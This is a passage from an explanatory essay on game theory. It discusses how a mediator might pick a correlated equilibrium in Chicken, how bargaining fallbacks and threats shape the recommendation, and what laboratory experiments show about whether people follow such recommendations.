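One reply is to measure everybody's payoffs in money. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, do this by assuming that an extra dollar always adds one unit to a player's payoff. Suppose column's larger numbers are dollars, and column would pay ten times as much as row for the same improvement. If the drivers can pay each other, recommending the outcome with the greatest total payoff is easy to justify. Column can dare every time and pay row 10, which leaves row with 12 and column with 60. Both do better than under the 5.25 lottery,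 which gives row 5.25 and column 52.5.

The manager in this problem can only recommend actions, so row never gets the 10. Row yields every time and ends up with 2, even though column could have paid compensation. Willingness to pay also depends on wealth. If column would pay more only because column is richer, the greatest-total rule gives priority to the richer driver. A payoff that rises with money at a constant rate also rules out risk aversion.

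Another reply is to rescale each player's payoffs so that their worst outcome counts as 0 and their best as 1. In Chicken this undoes the factor of ten, because both drivers' original payoffs run from 0 to 7. But the range can depend on outcomes that nobody would choose. Suppose column's car also has an ejector seat, and using it gives column −7 and row 0 whatever row does. Column has no reason to use it, and no Pareto-efficient equilibrium recommends it. Column's payoffs now run from −7 to 7, though, so each unit counts half as much as one of row's. This weight of $1/2$ is below the threshold of $7/13$, so the greatest-total rule switches to "row always dares" and column loses 3.25.

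The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule uses a narrower range, from a player's fallback payoff to their best equilibrium payoff, so the ejector seat affects the rule only if it changes the fallback. But scaling players' payoffs to any common range treats their stakes as equal, which is wrong in the ambulance case.

Choosing the distribution with the greatest total payoff seems reasonable when the manager has outside evidence that the players' stakes are roughly similar, as they might be for two ordinary drivers. Without such evidence, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules are safer, but to use them the manager needs to know what happens if the players don't agree.

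### How far the fallback moves the answer

If the fallback is the mixed Nash equilibrium, which pays each driver $14/3$, the Nash solution is the 5.25 lottery. Suppose instead that without an agreement the drivers would toss a fair coin, play the mixed equilibrium on heads, and have row dare and column yield on tails. The fallback payoffs are then about (5.83, 3.33). The relevant efficient equilibria are again those between the 5.25 lottery and "row always dares", where $13v_1+7v_2=105$. By the earlier calculation for an unequal fallback, row gains about 0.22 over the fallback and column about 0.42, so the Nash solution is about (6.06, 3.75). Row dares alone 60% of the time and column only 13%. Changing only the fallback has lowered column's payoff by 1.5.

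For fallback payoffs $d_1$ and $d_2$, whenever the solution lies strictly between those two equilibria, it is

$$v_1=\frac{d_1}{2}+\frac{105-7d_2}{26}, \qquad v_2=\frac{d_2}{2}+\frac{105-13d_1}{14}.$$

Row gains half a unit for every unit added to its own fallback payoff, and about 0.27 for every unit removed from column's. So row can benefit from having a better fallback or from making column's worse.

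Small differences don't change the recommendation when it is the 5.25 lottery, because the line of efficient equilibria bends there. The Nash rule keeps selecting that lottery as long as neither driver gains more than $13/7$ times as much from it as the other.

### Playing on without an agreement

The simplest assumption is that players who can't agree will play a Nash equilibrium. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* gives this some support. It studies bargaining between two sides who play a game in every period until they agree. For some games, the only payoffs they can sustain while they disagree are those of a Nash equilibrium, and they agree immediately. But in general the bargaining has many possible outcomes, some of them wasteful.

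Chicken has three Nash equilibria, and each leads to a different recommendation when used as the fallback. With the mixed equilibrium, the manager recommends the 5.25 lottery. If row would always dare without an agreement, the fallback is (7, 2), and the manager can offer row nothing in return for a concession. The same is true of column at (2, 7). So a manager who uses a Nash equilibrium as the fallback still has to say which one.

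Using the maximin payoffs as the fallback avoids this choice, because every game has only one set of them. A player's maximin payoff is the most that player can guarantee whatever the others do. In Chicken, the maximin payoffs are (2, 2), and with this fallback the Nash rule selects the 5.25 lottery.

This fallback may not describe anything the players would do. If both drivers played safe, both would yield and get 6, which is more than any even-handed CCE gives them. A driver who yields gets 2 only if the other dares, and the other then gets 7. To arrive at (2, 2), we have to assume that each driver faces a hostile opponent, even though neither driver behaves like one.

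In Piero Tedeschi's *Bargained-correlated equilibria* (1995), the players negotiate over which correlated equilibrium to use. The paper has a similar weakness, because no play of the game produces its fallback payoffs. A bargaining rule can still use these payoffs as a reference point, but a player cannot learn from them what will happen if the talks fail.

### Choosing a fallback in order to threaten

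Players may also choose what they will do if talks fail in order to influence the agreement. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the bargaining problem to cover such threats. Each player first commits to a strategy, possibly a random one, to use if there is no agreement. The two strategies determine the fallback, and the players then receive the Nash bargaining solution for that fallback, so each chooses the threat that leads to the best final bargain for themselves.

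Nash let the players bind themselves to any agreement. A manager could run the same procedure and allow only CCEs. In Chicken, the drivers' plans for a breakdown would then lead to these final payoffs:

| | Column plans to dare | Column plans to yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plans to dare** | 5.25, 5.25 | 7, 2 |
| **Row plans to yield** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

If both plan to dare, the fallback is a crash worth (0, 0), and the manager proposes the 5.25 lottery. If both plan to yield, no CCE is better for either driver without being worse for the other, so they let the talks fail and get 6 each. The new game differs from Chicken only in the top-left entry, but this makes it a prisoner's dilemma, in which planning to dare is better whatever the other driver plans. Both drivers therefore threaten a crash that neither wants, and they reach the same agreement as they would if the mixed Nash equilibrium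 were the fallback.

Threats matter more when one player is better placed to make them. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, give an example that looks even-handed at first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| **Bottom** | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

Each player can guarantee a payoff of 0, and the highest total payoff is 3. Top-left and bottom-right are both Nash equilibria, and the mixed Nash equilibrium gives both players 0. With the mixed equilibrium as the fallback, under the Nash rule the manager tosses a fair coin to choose between top-left and bottom-right, which gives each player 1.5 on average.

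But row can threaten to play top, which leaves column exactly 1 behind row whatever column does, and column has no equivalent threat. If row threatens top and column threatens right, the fallback is (−1, −2), and adding equal gains of 3 gives (2, 1). A manager who uses Nash's threat game therefore always recommends top-left. The manager can implement that recommendation in this game because top-left is an equilibrium. Column gets a third less than under the coin flip.

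### The cooperation-competition value

When players can also pay each other, the threat game has a simple solution. Kalai and Kalai split any two-player game into a competitive part, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and a cooperative part, in which both always get the same:

$$(u_1,u_2)=\Big(\frac{u_1-u_2}{2},\frac{u_2-u_1}{2}\Big)+\Big(\frac{u_1+u_2}{2},\frac{u_1+u_2}{2}\Big).$$

The cooperation-competition value, or coco value, splits a two-player game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. Each player gets the best payoff in the cooperative part plus what they can secure in the competitive part. If $s$ is the greatest total in the payoff table and $d$ is the largest lead the first player can guarantee over the second, the first player gets $(s+d)/2$ and the second gets $(s-d)/2$. Kohlberg and Neyman credit Lloyd Shapley with first noticing this form of Nash's solution,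 which Kalai and Kalai found independently.

Kalai and Kalai illustrate the coco value with two hot-dog vendors. The first makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. Each can go to the beach, which has 200 customers, or the airport, which has 80, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. The beach is better for each vendor whatever the other does, so without an agreement they make $300 and $100. The best total is $680, with the first vendor at the beach and the second at the airport. The coco value selects this arrangement and has the first vendor pay the second $160, leaving them with $440 and $240.

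*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) shows that all the major solutions with variable threats agree once two players can pay each other. A payment moves a dollar from one player to the other without loss, so the agreements with the greatest total lie on a straight line along which one player gains a dollar for each dollar the other gives up. From any given fallback, the standard rules then all give the two players equal gains.

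Five axioms also uniquely determine the value. The players' total must be as large as possible, and a player who gets more than the other in every cell must get the larger share. Adding a constant to a player's payoffs must add the same constant to their share. Adding an action that only duplicates a mixture of old ones must not change either share. Gaining an action must never reduce a player's share.

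In Chicken, the competitive part is worth 0, because both drivers do best in it by daring. The best payoff in the cooperative part is 6, from mutual yielding. So the value is 6 for each driver, and no payment is needed. But mutual yielding is not a CCE, so the manager can't sustain it.

The vendors' case is worse for the manager because the only CCE is for both to go to the beach, so the manager cannot raise the total above $400. Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that their value requires binding agreements, payments between the players, and players who are indifferent to risk. A manager who can only recommend cannot rely on any of these.

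The fallbacks considered so far give the following results in Chicken. All but the last row use the Nash rule and allow only CCEs:

| Fallback | Payoffs without agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 4.67, 4.67 | 5.25, 5.25 |
| "Row always dares" | 7, 2 | 7, 2 |
| Half of each | 5.83, 3.33 | 6.06, 3.75 |
| Maximin payoffs | 2, 2 | 5.25, 5.25 |
| Threat game | 0, 0 | 5.25, 5.25 |
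| Coco value | 0, 0 | 6, 6 (not a CCE) |

### What a threat is worth

Kohlberg and Neyman extend the value to any number of players. For each group, they consider a contest in which the group tries to maximize its own total payoff minus everybody else's, and the others try to minimize it. With $n$ players, player $i$ then gets

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\delta_{i,k},$$

where $\delta_{i,k}$ is the average result of this contest over all groups of size $k$ that include player $i$.

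One of their examples is an official whose approval a large number of people need before they can produce anything. The official contributes no output but can stop all of it, and the formula gives the official about a quarter of the total. Two officials get 42% between them if both must approve, but only 8.5% if approval from either is enough. If refusing without a good reason costs the official a fraction $c$ of the lost output, the single official's share falls to $(1-c)^2/4$, which is about 6% when $c$ is a half.

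Kohlberg and Neyman present the value as an estimate of what a position is worth to its holder, including bribes, and suggest using it to design rules that make corruption less tempting. That seems the right use for it. A manager predicting a deal between two hard bargainers should account for their threats, but that doesn't mean a manager recommending a distribution should give people higher payoffs for being able to do damage.

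Ray and Vohra (2024) give threats by groups a more limited role. In their solution, a group's threat restricts which agreements are possible, but it isn't subtracted from the members' payoffs as a fallback is. The group therefore gains nothing extra from a threat that the agreement already satisfies.

### A correlated equilibrium as the fallback

The pseudonymous writer Diffractor objects in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that the coco value encourages players to invent ways of hurting each other. If a player acquires an action that costs them nothing and that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid, the coco value entitles the first player to $500, even if they never use the action.

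Diffractor traces the problem to the axiom that gaining an action must never make a player worse off, and uses Chicken to argue against it. Suppose row's car has no steering wheel, so row can only dare. A sensible column driver yields, which gives row 7 and is the only CCE with the payoffs used here. If the car then gets a steering wheel, the 5.25 lottery becomes available. Column can reasonably ask row to yield some of the time, and row gets less.

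The coco value treats the car without a wheel very differently. Column can threaten to crash into it, which would leave neither driver ahead, so the greatest total of 9 is split equally. Row, who can't swerve, has to pay column 2.5 not to cause a crash that would leave column with nothing too. Fitting the wheel then raises row's value from 4.5 to 6, as the axiom requires, but only because the coco value counts column's threat.

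Diffractor instead proposes a fallback in which each player does what is best for them if the talks really fail. A Nash equilibrium has this property, but Diffractor prefers a correlated equilibrium. Players who can coordinate on an agreement can presumably also coordinate on a fallback, and the set of correlated equilibria is convex. The players divide the gains over the fallback equally.

Whether this stops threats depends on which kind of correlated equilibrium the players use. Suppose row has a button that lowers column's payoff by 10 and row's by 0.1. Under the coco value, having the button raises row's payoff from 6 to 10.95 and lowers column's to 1.05. But pressing it always makes row slightly worse off, so no CE recommends it, and the button changes nothing when the fallback is a CE.

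Row can still profit from the button if the fallback is a CCE. Suppose a coin decides who dares, and row presses the button every time. Row expects 4.4 from signing up and at most 4 from staying out, so row is willing to sign up in advance. Column expects −5.5 and can't avoid the damage by staying out. The Nash rule then selects "row always dares". So even a manager who is free to recommend any CCE should require the fallback to be a CE.

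A button that row can press without lowering their own payoff is harder to rule out, because an indifferent driver may press it even in a CE. The $1,000 threat in Diffractor's example is of this kind. The manager could add a requirement that nobody does harm when they have an equally good alternative, but requiring best responses doesn't guarantee this.

### Bargaining over the fallback

Diffractor also raises the larger problem of how to pick one correlated equilibrium as the fallback. If the fallback is already Pareto-efficient within the set, the Nash rule can't improve on it and returns it. The rule can therefore select any efficient equilibrium, depending on the fallback, so drivers in Chicken who disagree about which equilibrium to recommend can disagree about the fallback in the same way.

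With more than two players, it is also unclear what a group would earn on its own. The players outside the group might act together as one player or separately, and each case has its own set of correlated equilibria. Diffractor calls the proposal unsatisfying for these reasons and asks readers to treat the problem as open.

A commenter on Diffractor's post suggests letting the players bargain over the fallback, then over the fallback for that bargain, and so on. This could go on forever, but the differences might shrink each time, until one player would rather let the other choose than spend more effort arguing.

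In Chicken the differences shrink quickly. Suppose that if the drivers can't agree on a fallback, a fair coin decides who names it. Each would name their own favourite, so each expects 4.5. They can then set aside every equilibrium that pays either of them less than that. Row's favourite among the rest pays row 5.65 and column 4.5, and column's favourite is the reverse. A coin toss between those two gives each driver an expected 5.08. Repeating the process with 5.08 as the new fallback gives 5.21, and the round after that gives 5.24. Each round reduces the shortfall from 5.25 to $3/13$ of its previous size.

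But the result depends on the first coin. If it gives row a three in four chance of naming the fallback, the first round is worth 5.75 to row and 3.25 to column. If every later coin is fair, the second round raises these payoffs to about (6.04, 3.79). That is already an efficient equilibrium, so there is nothing left to negotiate, and most of column's loss comes from the choice of the first coin.

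Esteban and Sákovics make the starting assumption explicit with a function that assigns a fallback to every set of possible agreements. The players reach a series of partial agreements, each leaving a smaller set and a new fallback. The series converges to the final agreement. The function represents how a conflict between the players would turn out, so it reflects their relative power. A manager who uses it avoids the endless regress by specifying that power at the start.

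*Cooperative Oracles* tries to do without a fallback. Each player marks the outcomes in which they don't feel exploited. If these sets meet a continuity condition, at least one outcome is acceptable to everyone, and the players choose a Pareto-optimal one from the outcomes they all accept.

One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which full cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. Each player thinks it fair to cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give them 1.1 and the other 0.8. To discourage the other from holding out for more, each lowers the 0.8 they will let the other get by 0.1 for every unit their own payoff falls short of 1.1. In the best outcome that both accept, each gets about 0.77. They lose almost a quarter of the payoff from full cooperation, but neither gains by inflating their idea of what is fair.

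The method can select cooperation, which a manager cannot recommend because it is not a CCE in this game. If one player is content to cooperate whatever happens, many outcomes can be both acceptable and Pareto-optimal, and the post's choice among them is arbitrary. A commenter suggests repeating the procedure on the remaining outcomes. According to the reply, the proof relies on each player being able to rule out outcomes by changing their own action, which they can no longer do once only the Pareto-optimal outcomes are left.

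### Threats as policies

Diffractor dismisses the crash as a fallback because a driver would not want to go through with it once the talks had failed. The strongest reply, from another comment on the same post, is that Diffractor judges the action only after the failure. Under updateless decision theory and functional decision theory, two proposals for how agents should decide, an agent chooses the policy that does best overall and then sticks to it. A policy of daring if the talks fail may be the best one because of its effect on the talks, even if carrying it out would be bad for the driver. In the table of breakdown plans for Chicken, planning to dare is always better than planning to yield.

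This makes the crash a less absurd fallback than Diffractor suggests, but it relies on the talks almost always succeeding. If they sometimes fail, the drivers have a reason to soften their threats. If column still plans to dare but row now plans to yield up to 40% of the time, the Nash rule still selects the 5.25 lottery, because of the bend in the line of efficient equilibria, and both drivers do better than before when the talks fail. Diffractor similarly notes that players whose negotiations actually break down will start to regret the threats they chose.

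Choosing policies in advance also doesn't clearly favour the person making the threat. According to a comment on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, the two sides face much the same decision. A target can commit to ignoring threats so that nobody makes them, and a threatener can commit to threatening regardless of the target's policy. If both reason this way, the threat is made and carried out. So neither side can count on the other to adapt, and the manager can't tell from decision theory alone which policy will prevail.

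Threats are easier to believe when players deal with each other repeatedly. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce apply Nash's idea to two players who meet indefinitely and can sign contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in a single meeting. Two firms that compete every week can punish each other for a while and then return to negotiating, whereas two drivers who crash may not be able to negotiate again.

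The commenter who defends the crash also objects that using a Nash equilibrium as the fallback would give players an incentive to change their preferences before the bargaining starts. If one driver came to enjoy daring so much that it was always the better choice, the other's only sensible option would be to yield. The commenter doesn't put much weight on this objection, since players may have reasons to misrepresent or change their preferences under the coco value as well.

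The same commenter then suggests using what actually happens when bargaining breaks down as the fallback. Players then have no reason to prefer a breakdown to an agreement that improves on the fallback for both. But if they always agree, nobody observes the fallback, so the manager has to learn from cases where agreement failed. This still rewards players who have carried out threats in the past, but not those who have only thought of new ones. A manager installing lights at an old crossing could start by counting how often drivers there have dared, yielded and crashed.

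## Do people follow the recommendation?

The equilibrium conditions give a player no reason to follow the manager if she expects the others to ignore him. Suppose the manager in Chicken announces the 5.25 lottery, but each driver believes the other will still play the mixed Nash equilibrium. A recommendation then carries no information about what the other driver will do, so both may as well play the mixed equilibrium and get 4.67 each. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, point out that players can ignore the manager in this way at any of the game's Nash equilibria, and Chicken has three. A manager therefore adds equilibria without removing any, and Duffy, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Coordination via correlation*, note that this makes the coordination problem worse.

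Everybody doing the opposite of what they hear can even be an equilibrium. If both drivers reverse every recommendation from the 3.6 lottery, each dares alone two times in five and both yield one time in five. Each then expects a payoff of 4.8, and neither would gain by starting to obey.

### Why a cleverer scheme doesn't help

Kar, Ray and Serrano (2005), in *Multiple Equilibria as a Difficulty in Understanding Correlated Distributions*, ask whether some other procedure could make the chosen lottery the only equilibrium outcome. Both players send messages, and a fixed rule turns each pair of messages into a lottery over joint actions. The designer knows that the game is a version of Chicken but doesn't know the exact payoffs. The procedure succeeds if, whatever the payoffs are, its only Nash equilibrium outcome is the lottery that the selection rule picks for those payoffs.

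This fails, for example, when the designer wants the greatest total payoff. Suppose a crash in Chicken still gives 0 but every other payoff is 1 lower, so the payoffs are 6 for daring alone, 1 for yielding alone and 5 each for mutual yielding. The equilibrium with the greatest total then gives each of the three crash-free outcomes probability 1/3. Some pair of messages must produce that lottery, and neither player can gain by changing their message.

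Restoring the original payoffs raises the lottery's value to each player by exactly 1, because the lottery never leads to a crash. The value of any lottery a player could switch to rises by at most 1, so neither player gains by switching, and the same messages are still an equilibrium. But they produce the lottery with value 5, and the designer wants the one with value 5.25.

Kar and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any rule that chooses an equilibrium with no chance of a crash and some chance of each of the other three outcomes. These rules violate a condition called Maskin monotonicity. The published version, *A difficulty in implementing correlated equilibrium distributions* (Ray, Kar and Serrano, 2008), states the result for any particular correlated equilibrium. A rule that recommends a coin flip between the one-sided outcomes in every version of Chicken seems to avoid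 this problem, because its recommendation never has to change. But if the manager has no power to enforce the recommendation, the drivers can still ignore the coin.

The designer can get as close as they like to the target, because a crash is bad for both players and can deter them. Another procedure has the whole set of correlated equilibria as its equilibrium outcomes, but the manager would still have to choose one.

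### Better and worse lotteries in Chicken

Theory therefore leaves open whether people will follow, and economists have tested it by paying volunteers to play. Duffy and Feltovich had 192 people, mostly undergraduates, play a version of Chicken in which a crash pays 0, daring alone pays 9, yielding alone pays 3 and mutual yielding pays 7. Each person played 40 rounds against changing opponents, half with recommendations and half without. The experimenters announced the odds and stressed that following was optional. They used four lotteries, with 48 people for each:

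| Lottery | Both dare | Each dares alone | Both yield | Payoff if followed | Recommendations followed | Rate if everyone ignored them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 6.33 | 73% | 53% |
| Coin flip | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 6.00 | 67% | 50% |
| With crashes | 1/5 | 2/5 | 0 | 4.80 | 54% | 48% |
| Not an equilibrium | 0 | 1/10 | 4/5 | 6.80 | 60% | 58% |

The last column shows how often people playing the mixed Nash equilibrium would have matched their recommendations by chance. That equilibrium has a payoff of 5.4, and play without recommendations was close to the equilibrium on average.

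The lottery with the highest payoff isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to yield would do better by daring. People followed it less over time, and in the last five rounds they followed 51% of its recommendations, compared with 76% for the three-way lottery. So a manager who drops the equilibrium conditions to offer everyone a higher payoff can't expect people to follow the recommendation, even when both players would be better off if they did.

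People followed the lottery with crashes only slightly more often than chance. It is an equilibrium, but it pays less than the mixed Nash equilibrium. A player told to dare should dare only if the other player yields at least 60% of the time. Given how often people disobeyed, the other player yielded only about 59.5% of the time, so obeying that recommendation brought no benefit.

This result counts against the neutral rules, because in the original Chicken the maximum-Gini and maximum-entropy lotteries also give drivers a lower expected payoff than the mixed Nash equilibrium. Nobody seems to have tested either lottery, but drivers who know the odds have little reason to prefer one to having no manager.

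It is less clear that people benefit from the greatest-total rule's extra payoff. If they had always followed the recommendations, they would have earned a third of a point more on average with the three-way lottery than with the coin flip. They actually averaged 5.44 with the three-way lottery and 5.65 with the coin flip, compared with 5.39 when they had no recommendations. None of the differences between the lotteries was statistically significant, but imperfect obedience was enough to eliminate the three-way lottery's predicted advantage.

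### Expecting other people to disobey

Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, tried to find out why people disobey. In their version of Chicken, a crash pays 3, daring alone pays 48, yielding alone pays 9 and mutual yielding pays 39. The manager has each player dare alone with probability 3/8 and both yield with probability 1/4. Like the 5.25 lottery, this equilibrium has the greatest total payoff, and it has the same weakness: a player told to yield expects 21 whether they obey or dare.

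According to Duffy and Feltovich, subjects followed about 80% of the recommendations in the main treatment. Subjects earned well above the mixed Nash payoff, but less than the lottery's expected payoff. Cason and Sharma, however, stressed that their subjects were reluctant to follow certain recommendations.

Cason and Sharma then replaced one player in each pair with a computer program that always followed its recommendations. The remaining players now followed theirs well enough to produce the intended equilibrium. People might have disobeyed earlier because they disliked seeing somebody else get more, which would not matter with a program. To test this, they ran another treatment in which a human subject received whatever the program earned, and the players still followed. They conclude that people had disobeyed because they were unsure what the others expected and would do, not because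 of how they felt about the others' payoffs.

A manager could therefore get more players to follow the recommendation, without changing the lottery, by giving them better reason to trust one another. Experience can provide some of that reason. Duffy and Feltovich found that people were more likely to follow recommendations if doing so had worked better for them in earlier rounds than disobeying, although this explained only a small part of their behaviour.

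### When one player gets much more

Inequality had a larger effect in a different game. *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations* (Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal, 2018) used versions of Battle of the Sexes. The two players get nothing if they choose the same action. If they choose different actions, one gets a larger payoff than the other. A computer picked at random, with equal odds, who should get the larger payoff and told each player which action to choose.

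The experiment had 288 subjects in Istanbul, with 48 in each of six games. Each person played nine rounds with automatic recommendations, nine without any, and nine in which one player in each pair chose whether to request them. With automatic recommendations, the results were:

| Larger and smaller payoff | Expected payoff if followed | Followed when told to take the larger | Followed when told to take the smaller |
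|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 1 | 4.0 | 91% | 58% |
| 10 and 1 | 5.5 | 87% | 47% |
| 13 and 1 | 7.0 | 92% | 41% |
| 10 and 4 | 7.0 | 94% | 67% |
| 13 and 7 | 10.0 | 87% | 79% |
| 10 and 7 | 8.5 | 92% | 84% |

Raising the larger payoff from 7 to 13 while keeping the smaller one at 1 increased everyone's expected payoff from the coin flip, but it made the unlucky player less willing to follow the recommendation. The lotteries in the third and fourth rows have the same expected payoff, yet unlucky players followed 41% of the time in one and 67% in the other. Players also obeyed more often when they had more to lose by disobeying. In the games with payoffs of 7 and 1, 10 and 4, and 13 and 7, the gap between the two payoffs is always 6, but the unlucky player gives up 1, 4 or 7, respectively, by disobeying. The formal margin is half the amount given up.

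Anbarcı and colleagues attribute the pattern to a dislike of getting less than the other player. Some people would rather both get nothing than receive 1 while the other player gets 13. But players may also have disobeyed partly to earn more money. A player who refuses the 1 gets 13 if the other player also disobeys, so refusing pays on average if the chance of that is above one in fourteen, or about 7%. Players who were meant to get the 13 disobeyed 8% of the time, just enough to make refusing worthwhile. Disobedience also paid on average in the game with payoffs of 10 and 1.

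Doubts about the other player can't fully explain why people disobeyed, though, unless they badly misjudged one another. In the game with payoffs of 10 and 1, when at least one player in the pair had requested recommendations, lucky players followed them 98% of the time. Unlucky players would then have averaged about 0.98 by obeying and 0.18 by disobeying, but obeyed only half the time. Their disobedience fits poorly with Cason and Sharma's finding that other people's earnings made no difference. Perhaps the dislike of inequality matters most when acting on it means giving up only 1.

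Players requested recommendations 78% of the time, with no clear difference between the six games. Many people therefore seem to have wanted the coin flip beforehand and then objected to the result. This is a problem for a manager who relies on fairness, because all six coin flips give both players the same expected payoff, so fairness rules that look only at expected payoffs would approve of them equally. The evidence gives a practical reason to also consider the gap between the players' payoffs after the draw.

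Equal chances may matter little to whether people follow a recommendation. Kurz, Orland and Posadzy (2017), cited by Anbarcı and colleagues, varied how likely each player in an experiment was to get the favoured role and found little effect on whether people followed. Anbarcı and colleagues also quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who compared a mediator to the white line down the middle of a road. The line could be well off centre before drivers on the narrower side would gain by ignoring it. In Chicken, then, a manager could probably use one of the unequal lotteries that the bargaining rules select without losing many followers, as long as the driver who does worse still has enough to lose by disobeying.

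### What disobeying costs

*Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices* (Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2024) compares two lotteries with the same expected payoff. The game is the version of Chicken in which many equilibria give both drivers an expected payoff of 14. A crash gives each driver 2, mutual yielding gives each 14, and a driver who dares alone gets 17 while the other gets 11. In the experiment, 96 subjects each played 20 rounds with changing partners. Half received recommendations from a coin flip between the two outcomes in which one driver dares alone, and half from the three-way lottery.

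| Lottery and recommendation | Expected loss from disobeying | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip, dare | 3 | 69% |
| Coin flip, yield | 9 | 88% |
| Three-way, dare | 3 | 65% |
| Three-way, yield | 3 | 75% |

People followed "yield" significantly more often when disobeying would lower their payoff by 9 instead of 3. The rates at which they followed "dare" didn't differ significantly between the two lotteries, and disobeying it would lower their payoff equally under both. This supports choosing a lottery that makes obeying clearly better than disobeying, and it counts against the 5.25 lottery, under which a driver told to yield loses nothing by daring.

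Whether people follow a recommendation also depends on more than the size of the loss from disobeying. In Duffy and Feltovich's game, a player told to dare would lose 2 by yielding under either the coin flip or the three-way lottery, but people followed the coin flip 57% of the time and the three-way lottery 74% of the time. One possible reason is that under the coin flip both players are never told to yield, and some of those told to dare may have been hoping for mutual yielding. Bone and colleagues report signs of this in a parallel experiment, where people who disobeyed a coin flip seemed to be aiming for the cooperative outcome. If so, a manager has some reason to include mutual yielding in the lottery, even if that makes the margin smaller.

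People might also follow recommendations more often if they can easily understand the lottery. The coin flip is simpler than the three-way lottery because each player can infer exactly what the other has heard. In Bone and colleagues' experiment, people followed 78% of recommendations from the coin flip and 72% from the three-way lottery, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In Duffy and Feltovich's experiment, the three-way lottery did better. Fiala's online experiment on matching offers more direct evidence. People took the recommended action too rarely even when individual and group interests were aligned. They took it even less often when those interests clashed, largely because some misunderstood the policy.

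All of these lotteries had round odds, but other lotteries a manager might recommend do not. In Chicken, the Nash bargaining solution for the unequal fallback has the row player dare alone 31.5% of the time and the column player 22.8%, and the maximum-Gini lottery leads to a crash five times in 34. A manager who used either would be relying on people to work out from such numbers why they should obey.

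Following most of the time may not be enough to make the manager useful. The payments that Bone and colleagues report work out to about 13.0 points a round with the coin flip and 12.5 with the three-way lottery, both less than the 13.25 that the mixed Nash equilibrium pays without a manager. The experiment had no group without recommendations, so the subjects might have done worse than the equilibrium on their own. But the result shows that a few disobedient players can erase the gains from coordination.

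### Signing up before the draw

In all of these experiments, people heard a recommendation and then decided whether to follow it. In a CCE, they decide whether to commit before hearing the recommendation. Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta (2020) tested this directly in *Nash vs. Coarse Correlation* with 264 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Lancaster University. They used the three-by-three game from the 1978 literature with 5s in place of the 7s, so the Nash equilibrium pays each player 3 and the equal lottery over the diagonal pays 10/3.

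In the main treatment, 48 people played 20 rounds with changing partners. In each round, each member of a pair decided separately whether to let the computer play for them according to the lottery. If only one accepted, the computer drew that person's action and the other chose freely. Individuals accepted 22% of the time, and less often as the rounds went on. Both members of a pair accepted in 6.5% of cases, and neither did in 64%. When neither accepted, 78% of pairs played the Nash equilibrium.

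Most choices favoured the same odds when no game was involved. Another 48 people chose between a certain £3 and a lottery that paid £2, £3 or £5 with equal probability. They chose the lottery 71% of the time, so risk aversion can't explain why so few had signed up. A further 24 people chose for themselves and a partner between £3 each and a lottery that paid either £3 each or £5 to one and £2 to the other. They chose the lottery 66% of the time, so a dislike of unequal outcomes is an unlikely explanation too.

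The game differs in that signing up is risky if the other player refuses. A player gains 2/3 by signing up if the partner also signs up, but loses 4/3 if the partner refuses and plays the Nash action. Signing up is therefore worthwhile only if the partner is at least two-thirds likely to do so, and hardly anybody had reason to be that confident. People were more likely to sign up if their partner in the previous round had done so.

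Georgalos and colleagues attribute the result to risk dominance. In a game with two equilibria like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. Here that action is refusing and playing Nash.

Their own data cast doubt on this explanation. In another treatment, 24 people played the original game and three versions with different payoffs. In the version with the highest payoffs, the Nash equilibrium pays 5 and the lottery about 7.33. If a partner is equally likely to sign up or to refuse and play Nash, signing up pays 4.83 on average and refusing pays 4.5. Signing up is therefore risk-dominant in this version, but Georgalos and colleagues found no systematic differences between the games. Both players signed up in under 5% of cases across all four games. It seems more likely that people simply expected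 others to refuse. They were right, and because so few signed up, refusing was the better choice in every version. However, each version lasted only five rounds, so people had little time to learn that one was different.

Maximizing the margin doesn't solve this problem. In the original game, dropping the Nash cell and tossing a coin between the other two diagonal cells raises the margin from 2/3 to 1, but it also raises the loss from signing up alone from 4/3 to 2. A player would still need to be two-thirds sure that the partner will sign up too. These subjects worried about signing up alone, and the margin doesn't measure that risk.

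A manager might do better to let the lottery take effect only if both players sign up. If the partner refused, both would then play the game as if there were no manager, and signing up would cost nothing. This departs from the usual definition of a CCE, in which the others keep following the lottery after one player leaves, and Georgalos and colleagues didn't test it. They do mention a game in which signing up alone is already safe:

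| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 3 |
| **Middle** | 0, 3 | 3, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 0 | 0, 3 | 3, 2 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random and expect 5/3. An equal lottery over the diagonal pays the row player 3 and the column player 2. A player who signs up while the other chooses at random still expects 5/3, so signing up doesn't lower their expected payoff even if the other player refuses. If people refused this lottery too, expecting others to refuse could not explain it.

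The experiment also tested the lottery without commitment, by giving a separate group of 48 people private recommendations from it that they could disobey. 89% of pairs played the Nash equilibrium when the computer recommended it, and 67% still played it when the computer recommended one of the other two cells. A manager who can't get people to commit therefore shouldn't count on habit or politeness to make them follow a CCE that isn't a CE.

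### Strangers, students and small stakes

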